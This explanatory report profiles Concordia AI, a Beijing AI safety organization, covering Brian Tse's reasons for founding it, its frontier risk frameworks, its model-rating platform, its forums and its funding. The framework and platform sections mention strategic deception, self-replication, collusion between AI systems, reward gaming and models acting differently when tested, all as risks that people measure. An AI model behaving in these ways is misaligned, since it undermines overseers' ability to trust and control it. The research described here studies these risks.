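# Concordia AI: Why Brian Tse Founded It, What It Does and Where It Stands

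## Why Brian Tse founded Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. A social enterprise earns income by trading but exists to serve a stated social purpose. Concordia also has an office in Singapore, according to the speaker notes for its 2025 public event, *AI Governance in Singapore*. Brian Tse (谢旻希) founded the organization and is its chief executive. He gave a short account of the founding on a podcast in 2025, when he had already been running Concordia for some years. His talks, slides and one co-written article from 2018 and 2019 are better evidence of what he thought at the time, because they date from before the founding or close to it.

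### Safety, security and the frontier

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a survey published by Concordia, defines AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of the systems themselves from attack and compromise. Stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) is a security problem. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon creates a safety problem, though Zhou, Ng and Tse accept that many people would also call it a security problem.

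The distinction is even less clear in Chinese, because a single term, 人工智能安全, covers both AI safety and AI security. Where a Chinese text leaves the meaning open, the survey uses "AI safety/security", as does the translation newsletter ChinAI, for example in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The ambiguity has practical effects. In 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse found that several influential Chinese industry associations had set up safety and security projects, but that these dealt mainly with content and data security.

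Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Concordia's 2024 survey also includes narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excludes military weapons. Its examples of frontier models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 "as well as more advanced models", though the threshold is now much higher. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reported that Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, had warned of it in May 2023. To Concordia's knowledge, he was the first chief executive of a major Chinese technology company to do so publicly.

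### From J.P. Morgan to Beijing

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety and governance, according to *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography from SCAI, a Singapore government conference on AI. He studied at the University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Harvard.

In the podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse did not mention the bank and began his story about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua and a deep learning hardware company, presumably a start-up (the machine-made transcript garbles names and has "setup"). He recalled the excitement over AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, but said he was more interested in the large governance questions it raised. He went to Britain to pursue them and became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group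 that started at Oxford. He presented his work at DeepMind in London, served as a senior advisor to the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society consortium, and consulted for OpenAI around 2019.

Tse's work for OpenAI concerned how an early language model, GPT-2, might affect society and how to release it. OpenAI at first withheld the full version in 2019, fearing that people would use it to impersonate others or write misleading news. Tse described himself as giving outside input, so his part in the decision may have been small. He also wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, and advised AI authors on publishing in China.

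He then went back to Beijing and did some work with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute founded in late 2018. He helped with what he called one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He did not name the document in the interview, but it was probably the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which he praised in a talk that year.

Tse said he founded Concordia "around that time". He gave no year, and neither do the biographies from GovAI and the Singapore conference. He placed GPT-2 and his return to Beijing just before the founding, which suggests 2019 or shortly after.

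Concordia AI was previously called "Concordia Consulting". GovAI still lists Tse as founder and CEO under that name, on a page with a 2026 copyright line. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions* gave both the English name and the Chinese one, 安远咨询. The present name keeps 安远 but replaces 咨询 ("consulting") with "AI". The organization was using it by the second half of 2023, when it signed the first issue of its newsletter as "Concordia AI (安远AI)". The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that it was still publishing under that name in late October 2026. Tse did not mention the change in the 2025 interview, so any explanation for it is a guess.

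### The argument of 2018 and 2019

Tse's early case for cooperation was more about war than AI. In 2018 he spoke in London at EA Global, the conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. He asked whether they should pay more attention to conflict between great powers, by which he meant the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Tse thought that scholars who call the period since 1945 a "Long Peace" were too optimistic. He cited the statistician Nassim Taleb, who holds that a war with ten million casualties happens only about once a century, so seventy years without one prove little. He also cited a 2015 poll of 50 experts on international relations, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that a nuclear war between great powers would kill at least 80 million people in the next twenty years.

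Tse then compared great power conflict to smoking, a risk factor that kills through several diseases. Such conflict could cause a nuclear winter and mass starvation. It could also destroy the cooperation that countries need to handle new technology, including AI. Countries that fear each other take more risks to get a technology first. His example was India, which developed nuclear weapons after its 1962 war with China. If states approached advanced AI the same way, developers might sacrifice safety research for speed, which Tse thought could lead to human extinction.

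Besides AI, Tse discussed space mining, geoengineering, gene editing and molecular nanotechnology. Commenting on the transcript, one reader wrote that AI and bioweapons seemed far more dangerous than space mining or gene editing. Tse was least certain about remedies, since dialogue might achieve little where interests did not already align, and trade would restrain only leaders who expected it to last. He mainly recommended more research.

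Tse came closer to describing something like Concordia when the moderator asked about the United Nations. He was "a little bit skeptical". He thought that AI was moving too quickly for the UN's bureaucracy and that private firms would play a large part in it, whereas states had driven the development of nuclear and biological weapons. He preferred nonprofits, cooperation between labs, and communities of researchers who could meet in one room and agree on principles.

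Such work needs people who know both sides, and Tse thought there were few of them. Todd and Tse proposed "China specialist" as a priority career in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* dates the article to February 2018. Todd and Tse argued that China was becoming more important to AI and to solving problems such as nuclear security and biosecurity, and that few effective altruists knew much about the country. They wrote that organizations in the movement struggled to find people who knew both its ideas and China, or who had connections with the relevant Chinese experts.

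80,000 Hours has since edited the text, so not every line of the current version, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, necessarily reflects Tse's opinion in 2018. It gives a rough target of at least ten people who have each spent three years studying the relevant topics or living in China. It also includes the statement, now out of date, that no Chinese organization explicitly works on long-term AI safety. If that statement dates from 2018, it describes the gap that Tse went on to fill.

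The same version has a long warning against mass outreach in China, on the grounds that a bad first message is hard to take back and a government blacklisting would be nearly irreversible. Early translations had already gone wrong. The Chinese phrase for "effective altruism" implied a great deal of self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, and one possible phrase for "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. The advice was to make a few strong connections with Chinese experts instead, and to leave any Chinese materials to people who understood the country deeply. The research behind the career advice came from an unnamed expert, almost certainly Tse, who had studied at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong and had worked for J.P. Morgan in Hong Kong and an AI start-up in Beijing.

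By January 2019 AI had become central to Tse's work. Tse (2019), in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, slides for a conference on beneficial AGI, addressed people who already worried about the technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The title adapts Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogan, "community of shared future for mankind". Near the start, Tse quoted and translated into Chinese a line from the OpenAI Charter about the danger that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions.

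He rested the case for coordination on three premises:

- AGI is a serious possibility in the coming decades.
- It carries significant uncertainties and risks.
- International cooperation on AI can benefit all sides.

For each of them, he quoted Chinese scientists or political leaders. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, expected AGI in perhaps 15 to 30 years. Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine learning researcher, wrote that serious researchers should not touch "strong AI" at all. Xi and Vice Premier Liu He had both called for international cooperation. The quotations show that such views existed near the top of Chinese science and politics. But Tse picked them to make a point, so they are weak evidence of how common the views were or whether anyone would act on them.

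Tse's slides list four routes to coordination: joint technical research on safety, Chinese membership of industry alliances, a cross-border research community, and links between Chinese and foreign ethical principles. The evidence for the first was thin. Tse listed partnerships such as those between MIT and the Chinese company SenseTime and between Huawei and the University of California, Berkeley, but he labelled them only as research and did not show that they dealt with safety. Under short-term challenges and long-term opportunities he put "AI safety vs AI security", a problem of vocabulary that Concordia's survey explained five years later. He asked the audience to support an emerging "Beijing Consensus in AI safety" through local partnerships, contact with researchers and technical workshops. His topics for further work included a "Track II dialogue" on AGI safety between China and the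 United States, meaning talks among people who hold no government office.

Later in 2019, Tse gave effective altruists a fuller version in a talk on cooperation between China and the West. He opened with three successes that he said had depended on cooperation among many countries. No one had used a nuclear weapon in war for seven decades (he said "detonated", which overlooks nuclear tests), parents had not had to worry about smallpox for almost four decades, and scientists expected the ozone layer to recover within the next three. He then discussed three kinds of AI risk.

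His example of an accident was the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe a trillion dollars off the American stock market and the shock spread abroad. He proposed shared safety workshops, common benchmarks and international technical standards. His example for misuse was GPT-2, since anyone who obtained such a model could deploy it in any country. He wanted AI labs to work out common norms on what to publish. His precedent was FIRST, an international body for sharing information on computer security incidents, which was formed after an early worm attack and by then listed ten American and eight Chinese members.

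Racing was the hardest of the three. Tse pointed to the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, saying engineers had switched off the emergency brake because its sensitivity would make them look bad beside their competitors. For races between states, he looked to China's 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first as a model, but admitted that nobody knew how to verify a similar promise about AI. His most ambitious proposal was for leading labs to copy a commitment in the OpenAI Charter. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it.

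The historical examples support Tse's argument less than he suggested. Smallpox and ozone loss hurt every country, and no government could gain a lead over its rivals by keeping them. 80,000 Hours also uses the ozone layer as a precedent, but concedes that AI may be harder because companies and governments want to be first to capture its benefits. Tse partly conceded this when he told the moderator that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is useful across the whole economy. He also set aside the subjects on which a Western sceptic would press him, which are industrial espionage, the fusion of civil and military research in China, and civil liberties, saying that a short talk could not do them justice.

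When asked about the Communist Party, Tse objected to the assumption that government involvement is bad in itself. He thought an AI safety conference held by Tsinghua with some official support would be a perfectly good place for researchers to meet. Someone with that view could run an organization in Beijing and deal with officials without seeing it as a compromise.

### The account of 2025

In the interview six years later, Tse said his reason for founding Concordia was "bridging these different worlds", referring to Chinese universities and start-ups, British policy research, Silicon Valley and the Beijing Academy of AI. He said he wanted people in different countries to discuss AI safety together and less in separate circles.

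The earlier texts support the explanation that Tse founded Concordia AI to act as a bridge. Todd and Tse complained of a shortage of go-betweens at least a year before the likely founding date, and the slides and talks of 2018 and 2019 repeatedly describe labs, researchers and unofficial dialogue as the means of cooperation. Tse also acted as a go-between when he translated the Charter.

Other parts of the account look more like hindsight. In 2025 Tse traced his interest in governance to AlphaGo, and his summary of his career mentioned neither effective altruism nor great power war. Yet in 2018 he presented AI to an audience of effective altruists as one of several dangers, and his underlying worry was that rival states would stumble into catastrophe. The AlphaGo story may well be true, but it leaves out his best-documented reasoning.

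He also said that Concordia had had a clear mission "since our day one" to advance global AI safety and governance. No statement of purpose from its first days is available to compare with this claim. The old name suggests a consultancy, and the GovAI biography that still uses it mentions translation, a talk at DeepMind and advice to authors. That is a more modest list than the standards work, company partnerships and forums that Tse described in 2025.

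In the talks, slides and article, he asked for research, specialists, workshops and promises between labs, but he never proposed a new organization. It is reasonable to infer that he founded Concordia to address the problems he had described, and his 2025 remark supports this, but he did not explain the decision at the time.

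## What Concordia AI says its mission is and how it pursues it

Concordia has worded its mission in several ways. In its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, it said it wanted AI that is safe and "aligned with global interests". On the podcast a year later, Tse spoke of advancing global AI safety and governance and did not mention interests. The newest and most specific wording is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, where Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote that Concordia aims to secure AI's benefits while "coordinating global preparedness for catastrophic risks from frontier AI". None of these versions sets a target that an outsider could check, so Concordia's activities are a better guide to its priorities.

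In 2024 Concordia named three areas of work: advising on AI governance in China, building up technical safety research there, and promoting international cooperation. In 2025 Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that the work was "roughly structured" around standards and policy, collaboration with AI companies and laboratories, and global dialogue. The main change is that direct work with developers replaced building a research field. Concordia still tracks Chinese safety research, but by 2025 it was also writing safety procedures for developers and would soon publish test results on their models.

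### Standards and policy

Tse said Concordia takes part in the relevant national standards committees and gives expert advice to government bodies. It also has a post in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. Standards matter because Chinese rules require companies to test consumer AI products before release, and standards can specify what to test for.

Chinese AI standards have moved towards covering the risks that Concordia works on. Early in 2025, Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that plans for technical standards had begun to include frontier risks. In September 2026, Concordia covered a new AI safety framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

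It is hard to tell how much of this is Concordia's doing. Many institutions help write Chinese standards, and the government has its own reasons to worry about AI. When Tse described the three areas, he gave a concrete example of the work with laboratories but none of a standard that Concordia had changed.

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Tse gave the example of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025. The framework is voluntary, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says Concordia and the laboratory intended it as a model for other developers to adopt. AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety group, lists its six parts as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. This means a developer decides what could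 go wrong, sets limits, tests the model against them, judges how serious the result is, reduces the risk and makes someone responsible for the process.

The current version, Framework 2.0, covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. It has specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

A red line marks an outcome deemed unacceptable. A yellow line is an early warning that a model may be getting close to a red line. For biology, one red line in the 2025 version is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To see whether a model is near it, developers run tests such as WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory biology. Someone still has to judge whether a model that scores well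 would really help a person who wanted to make a weapon, because neither test measures that directly.

The Shanghai laboratory had set out this two-line scheme in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper on advancing AI safety at the same pace as capability. It presents yellow lines as a supplement to existing company policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter assurance.

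Test results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone, and the zone determines what the developer should do next. In November 2026 Concordia published a companion framework for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. The table compares the general rules with the open-weight version, as Tse and colleagues describe them.

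| Zone | Frontier models in general | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their impact |
| Yellow | Release only with authorization and stronger safeguards, such as identity checks on users, filters on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where people use the model | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers, auditors or particular uses |
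| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend release until a new evaluation; if the weights are already public, rely on responses from the wider ecosystem |

Open-weight models need their own rules because most yellow-zone safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Once the weights are public, nobody can check who is using them or take them back. Attackers can also undo a model's safety training with a few harmful examples. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make, as well as the model they plan to release. They also want a lower threshold for what counts as dangerous. Removing hazardous material from the training data looks like one of the most durable defences they review, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never had. However, a user can still supply the missing information while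 the model is running.

The developer sets the threshold by judgment rather than by formula, comparing where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do with society's ability to absorb the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and screening of DNA orders, and unacceptable in one without them. This approach is hard to apply to a model that people in every country can download, because a developer who judged by its own country's defences would be putting countries with weaker ones at risk.

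Tse and colleagues also left loss of control out of the open-weight framework because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases that risk. They promise to add it if the evidence changes. The choice is debatable because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, a developer cannot recall an open model or make anyone install a fix, and both limits would matter a great deal if a model resisted human control.

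There is some evidence of the approach in use. The first technical report based on the Framework, to which Concordia's staff contributed, tested more than 20 models in 2025. It covered cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and persuasion, as well as AI doing its own research and development without control, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. None crossed a red line, but developers have since released much stronger models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, added practical ways to reduce the risks.

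Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 is a more telling case. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A leading Chinese developer was willing to delay an open release for safety reasons. But this is weak evidence that the framework changed anyone's behaviour, because Z.AI helped write the document that cites the release as an example, and the release came before the document.

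Outside opinion is mixed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, credits the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia with building on global best practice. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was uneven in other countries too.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

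Developers who apply the Framework test their own models. In late 2025, Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which lets outsiders compare models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In the launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia argued that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and that occasional third-party tests do not track change over time.

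Each model receives a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each field. Capability tests check, for example, whether a model can exploit a software vulnerability or find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Safety tests measure whether it refuses harmful requests, withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and answers honestly. Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, where capable models with poor safeguards rank as the most worrying.

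The launch post does not give the formula for the index, but it defines a related measure, the "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, B scores 70 and 50, and C scores 65 and 75. C is off the frontier because A is more capable and less safe. A and B are on it because no model is more capable than A or less safe than B. In Concordia's first results, most of the models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

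Those results covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index recorded to date had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because a running maximum can never fall, these figures track the riskiest model released so far and are a poor guide to the typical one. The GPT and Claude families stayed at a low risk level throughout, while the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in the three misuse fields. Grok's index rose sharply for loss of control, as did the index of Tencent's Hunyuan models for biology.

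Biological safeguards were particularly weak. On one set of harmful questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%. Meanwhile, four models outperformed human experts at finding faults in biological protocols. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones except in biology, where they scored notably lower.

By May 2026, Concordia AI's assessment had changed. In its report on the first quarter, the organization found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The misuse finding is more reliable, because a tester can ask a model a dangerous question and see whether it refuses, while loss of control is harder to test directly. In 2025 Concordia relied partly on an honesty test to assess this risk, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four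 models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. A low score is a reasonable warning sign, but a model could score well and still behave differently in use. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on July 19, 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The increase the year before was 17% to 50%. Some of the difference may come from the new version, if Concordia changed the tests or the scale, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. Crossing the index threshold also doesn't necessarily mean crossing a red line in the Framework, which would call for suspending a release.

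### Forums and summits

Tse had outlined much of this programme in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, where Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organizations invited. In remarks to the ministers' session, which Concordia AI published, he argued that because the future of AI was so uncertain and the stakes were so high, governments should apply the precautionary principle and agree on which risks the world would not tolerate.

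Tse wanted countries to start by defining concrete red lines. He pointed to a recent meeting of scientists in Beijing that had agreed on five, including deception and autonomous replication by advanced AI. Next, he wanted an international network to keep testing models for early warning signs in every major centre of AI development. He told the ministers that a government-affiliated think tank, at least two government-funded laboratories and several universities in China already did such testing. Finally, he wanted governments to agree in advance on how to respond when a model crosses a threshold. The response could include further safety research and closer human oversight until developers prove the model safe.

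The Framework of 2025 follows the same plan on a smaller scale, with red lines, early warnings and set responses. In Seoul, Tse asked governments for shared protocols, whereas the Framework depends on each developer's consent. He also asked for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence for governments, to cover the misuse of chemistry as well as biology. Concordia later included chemistry in its own monitoring.

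Concordia staff member Kwan Yee Ng belonged to that review's writing group in 2024 and is one of the writers of its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tse served on the steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement of research priorities that followed a meeting of scientists in May.

Concordia's own events take place mainly at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July. It hosted a forum there on frontier AI safety and governance on July 5, 2024, with speakers including Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio (Concordia AI, 2024). It held another in 2025, according to its *Special Edition* (2025). Premier Li Qiang opened the conference in both years.

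The 2026 conference carried even more political weight because Xi Jinping gave the keynote address, as DigiChina's *Forum* describes. Participants at Concordia's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum that July discussed open weights, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Bengio returned, alongside Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. Concordia also ran a workshop on open-weight models with FAR.AI, an American research group, and thanked the workshop's participants for their input to the November framework.

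That workshop is the clearest example of a meeting that contributed to a document. The forums' speaker lists are good evidence that Concordia can bring together senior people from several countries, but weaker evidence that the forums changed anyone's mind. Bengio, Zhou, Xue and Zhang all sat with Tse on the Singapore steering committee, so many of the people at these events already work together on AI safety.

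### The reports and newsletter

Concordia also tries to inform people outside China about AI safety there. It published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit, where Tse shared it with other participants. New editions followed in May 2024, in 2025 and in July 2026, the last with an interactive website. By the second edition, Concordia had briefed more than a dozen organizations on the findings, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

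For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia's staff collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 that dealt with the safety of frontier models and had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. They found almost 15 a month in the last six months of that period, compared with six a month in the seven months before. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, was the most common subject.

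To find the leading research groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear. A group qualified if at least one member held such a position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in the 2023 edition, because of a stricter rule and some reorganization. Concordia dropped five groups, merged two and added four. Tse told the podcast in 2025 that the newer report had found about 31 groups with "a few papers" each. That suggests growth, but the figures are comparable only if the criteria stayed the same.

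The method has other limits, some of which Concordia acknowledges. It leaves out safety research on smaller models, which partly explains why it found so little work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It also counts a minor preprint the same as a major advance. To check quality, Concordia looked at whether the senior researchers had won best-paper awards or ranked among the most cited scientists in their field, and found that those in eight of the 11 groups had at least one such honour. It called these measures "incomplete and lagging". They show that accomplished people had taken up safety research, but not that the research was good.

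Concordia has an interest in persuading foreigners that China takes AI safety seriously, because that would strengthen its case for cooperation. Tse argued in a 2025 opinion article for *Time* that China does take it seriously. But the 2024 report also includes less flattering findings, such as that only two of eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022 focused on frontier safety. Concordia also published its dataset, so other researchers can check which papers it counted.

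The newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers the months between reports. Each item summarizes a development and discusses its implications. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese body, that proposed international emergency procedures for halting the deployment of dangerous models. Concordia thought the proposal might influence China's main AI regulator, which has close ties to the conference. *AI Safety in China #26* followed how cybersecurity authorities and senior officials responded to security problems with OpenClaw, an AI agent. In early 2025 Concordia planned to publish monthly, but it published two issues in each of September and October 2026. By then the newsletter was also covering China's new export controls on AI and its talks with the United States.

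## Who works at Concordia AI and how it is paid for

Tse is Concordia's best-known figure, but other people write its newsletter and run much of its international work. Some of them also hold posts elsewhere, so readers can judge them by more than Concordia's own description.

### The staff

Kwan Yee Ng has the longest public record after Tse. She is a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University. According to her profile there, *Kwan Yee Ng*, she used to work at Peking University with Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of relations with the United States. At Concordia she has managed relations with the United Nations, the global AI safety summits and Track II dialogues, and published research on AI safety in China.

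Her title is Senior Program Manager in the Oxford profile and Head of International AI Governance in the programme for Concordia AI's Singapore event, from the second half of 2025. The profile is probably older, because it uses the original name of the international report on AI safety that she helped write.

Her work on that report is the best outside evidence of her standing. Thirty countries, the UN and the European Union supported the first version, and a panel of 75 experts oversaw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists her again, alongside people from the Alan Turing Institute, Apollo Research and the Carnegie Endowment. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, has some connection to her employer because he speaks at Concordia's forums, but a project backed by so many governments had plenty of other people to choose from.

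Ng also explains Chinese policy to foreign audiences. Her talk *AI Policy in China*, published by FAR.AI, sorted the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. In May 2024 she and Tse appeared on a Carnegie Council podcast to discuss Concordia's research.

Concordia's 2024 report lists Jason Zhou as first author, ahead of Ng and Tse. They thanked a "network of affiliates and collaborators" for reviewing sections and helping to compile the database of safety papers.

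Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write the newsletter. Of the 12 posts Concordia AI published from late May to the end of October 2026, Wagner signed eight, five of them with Lindblad. These posts covered subjects including China's draft AI laws, a new safety department at ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and DeepSeek's attempts to stop its agents from gaming their rewards, and also announced the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*. In September, Wagner alone wrote a longer piece on whether it is safe for China to open-source its best models. The two posts on Concordia's risk ratings have no named author in the archive.

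Jonathan Lee manages international governance projects from Singapore. He held foreign affairs and defence jobs in the Singapore government and has worked with leading AI labs on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. He co-wrote *State of AI Safety in Singapore* (July 2025), which argues that a small country can help shape safety norms without building the largest models itself.

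### Offices and recruitment

Concordia AI was active in Singapore by December 2024, when it and the AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop on AI safety testing for more than 20 specialists. The foundation develops tools for testing AI and belongs to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency.

The Singapore office looks for people who can follow Chinese debates and write about them in English. In an undated notice, *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, Concordia AI asked for professional Mandarin reading and listening skills, experience writing policy analysis in English, and at least half the year in Singapore. Candidates needed a graduate degree, or a first degree and one or two years of relevant work. Concordia preferred Singaporean citizens or permanent residents, and people who had already written about Chinese AI or technical subjects.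 The job included writing reports and making recommendations to international organizations and summits. The notice listed the pay only as "negotiable".

In 2025, an effective altruism website listed a job at Concordia AI in Beijing called *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*. The salary was US$76,000 to $108,000 a year, far above the city's average wage. The researcher would study how AI might make biological threats worse, develop threat models (accounts of who could cause harm and how) and look for ways to reduce the danger. They would have to spend at least 70% of the year in the Beijing office. These details may not be exact, because an AI system wrote the summary and the website filed the job under part-time roles, which fits poorly with the salary.

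If the pay range is accurate, Concordia competes for specialists who could work for a company or a foreign research institute. It also needs a fairly steady income. Five researchers at the bottom of that range would cost $380,000 a year before rent, travel or the computing needed to test models.

### What "certified social enterprise" means

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia called itself a "certified social enterprise" and the only social enterprise in China focused on AI safety and governance. The second claim doesn't rule out a university centre or government institute doing the same work under another legal form.

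China has no separate legal form for social enterprises. An organization registers in another form, often as a company or a non-profit, and can then apply for certification as a social enterprise. A scheme linked to the China Charity Fair in Shenzhen began certifying social enterprises in 2015, and cities including Beijing and Chengdu started their own schemes in 2018. The rules differ, but certifiers generally look for a stated social purpose, evidence that the organization pursues it, and a way of earning enough money to continue.

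A registered charity has a firmer legal status than a certified social enterprise. Under China's 2016 Charity Law, it must be a non-profit, is overseen by the civil affairs authorities and cannot distribute its surplus to founders or members. An ordinary company registers with the market regulator and can pay profits to its owners. A certified social enterprise can be either kind of organization, so certification alone does not determine whether it can distribute profits. Concordia did not name its certifier or legal form when it described itself in the 2024 report.

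"Social enterprise" describes Concordia better than "consultancy," which was part of its earlier name, because it has a stated public purpose as well as income from trade. It still earns some of its money from consulting, but it also gives away long reports and a database of research papers. The claim that it is certified as a social enterprise comes from Concordia itself.

### Where the money comes from

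Concordia devoted a full page of the 2024 report to conflicts of interest. It stated that it was "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group". It also disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that none of its financial dealings with them related to the report.

Concordia deserves credit for publishing this, but the page lists no clients or amounts and doesn't show how much of Concordia's income came from fees. It also doesn't mention foundations or private donors, so readers can't tell from it whether Concordia received large philanthropic grants or none at all.

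The promise about the report is also limited. It means that no client paid for the report, but some of the companies discussed in it may have been clients. Concordia said it was disclosing the potential conflict so that readers could take it into account. It also argued that advising people in China put it in a "unique position" to understand AI safety there.

Selling advice may be the most practical way to run such an organization in China. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers there as having "basically no money", according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). He blamed limited philanthropy and a lack of established full-time jobs, and argued that the rules favour people inside existing institutions. Concordia's own research points the same way, as 20 of the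 28 key safety research groups in its July 2026 report were at universities.

China does have a lot of charitable money. EconoTimes cites an estimate by Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the research group Yishan Data that social organizations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion of that, a little under a tenth. The estimate has no separate figure for AI safety, so we can't use it to check Corvino's description.

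Foreign grants are harder to use than fees for safety advice. China's Overseas NGO Law requires a foreign non-profit to register an office in the country or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the money. A company that wants safety advice can simply pay for it, but the seller then depends on its customers, and AI developers are among the most obvious ones.

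Concordia's claim to be free of government money also needs careful reading, because the organization has many connections with official bodies. Tse advises the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which Chinese government bodies organize, on AI governance. In 2026 IMDA and SGInnovate, a state-owned technology investor, supported an event that Concordia hosted in Singapore, according to Concordia's invitation, *Frontier AI Safety in 2026*. The support may have been a grant, but it could equally have been a room or publicity. None of this contradicts the 2024 statement, since an organization can work with officials without taking their money or belonging to them.

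Concordia also made the statement more than a year before publishing its risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the statement cannot show whether either partner paid the other for that work.

### Advising companies and rating their models

Concordia AI's funding has mattered more since late 2025 because it now publishes comparative risk ratings of AI models. Concordia describes the ratings platform as an effort to "independently evaluate" safety. Wendell Wallach also called Concordia "an independent Beijing-based organization" when he introduced Ng and Tse on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*.

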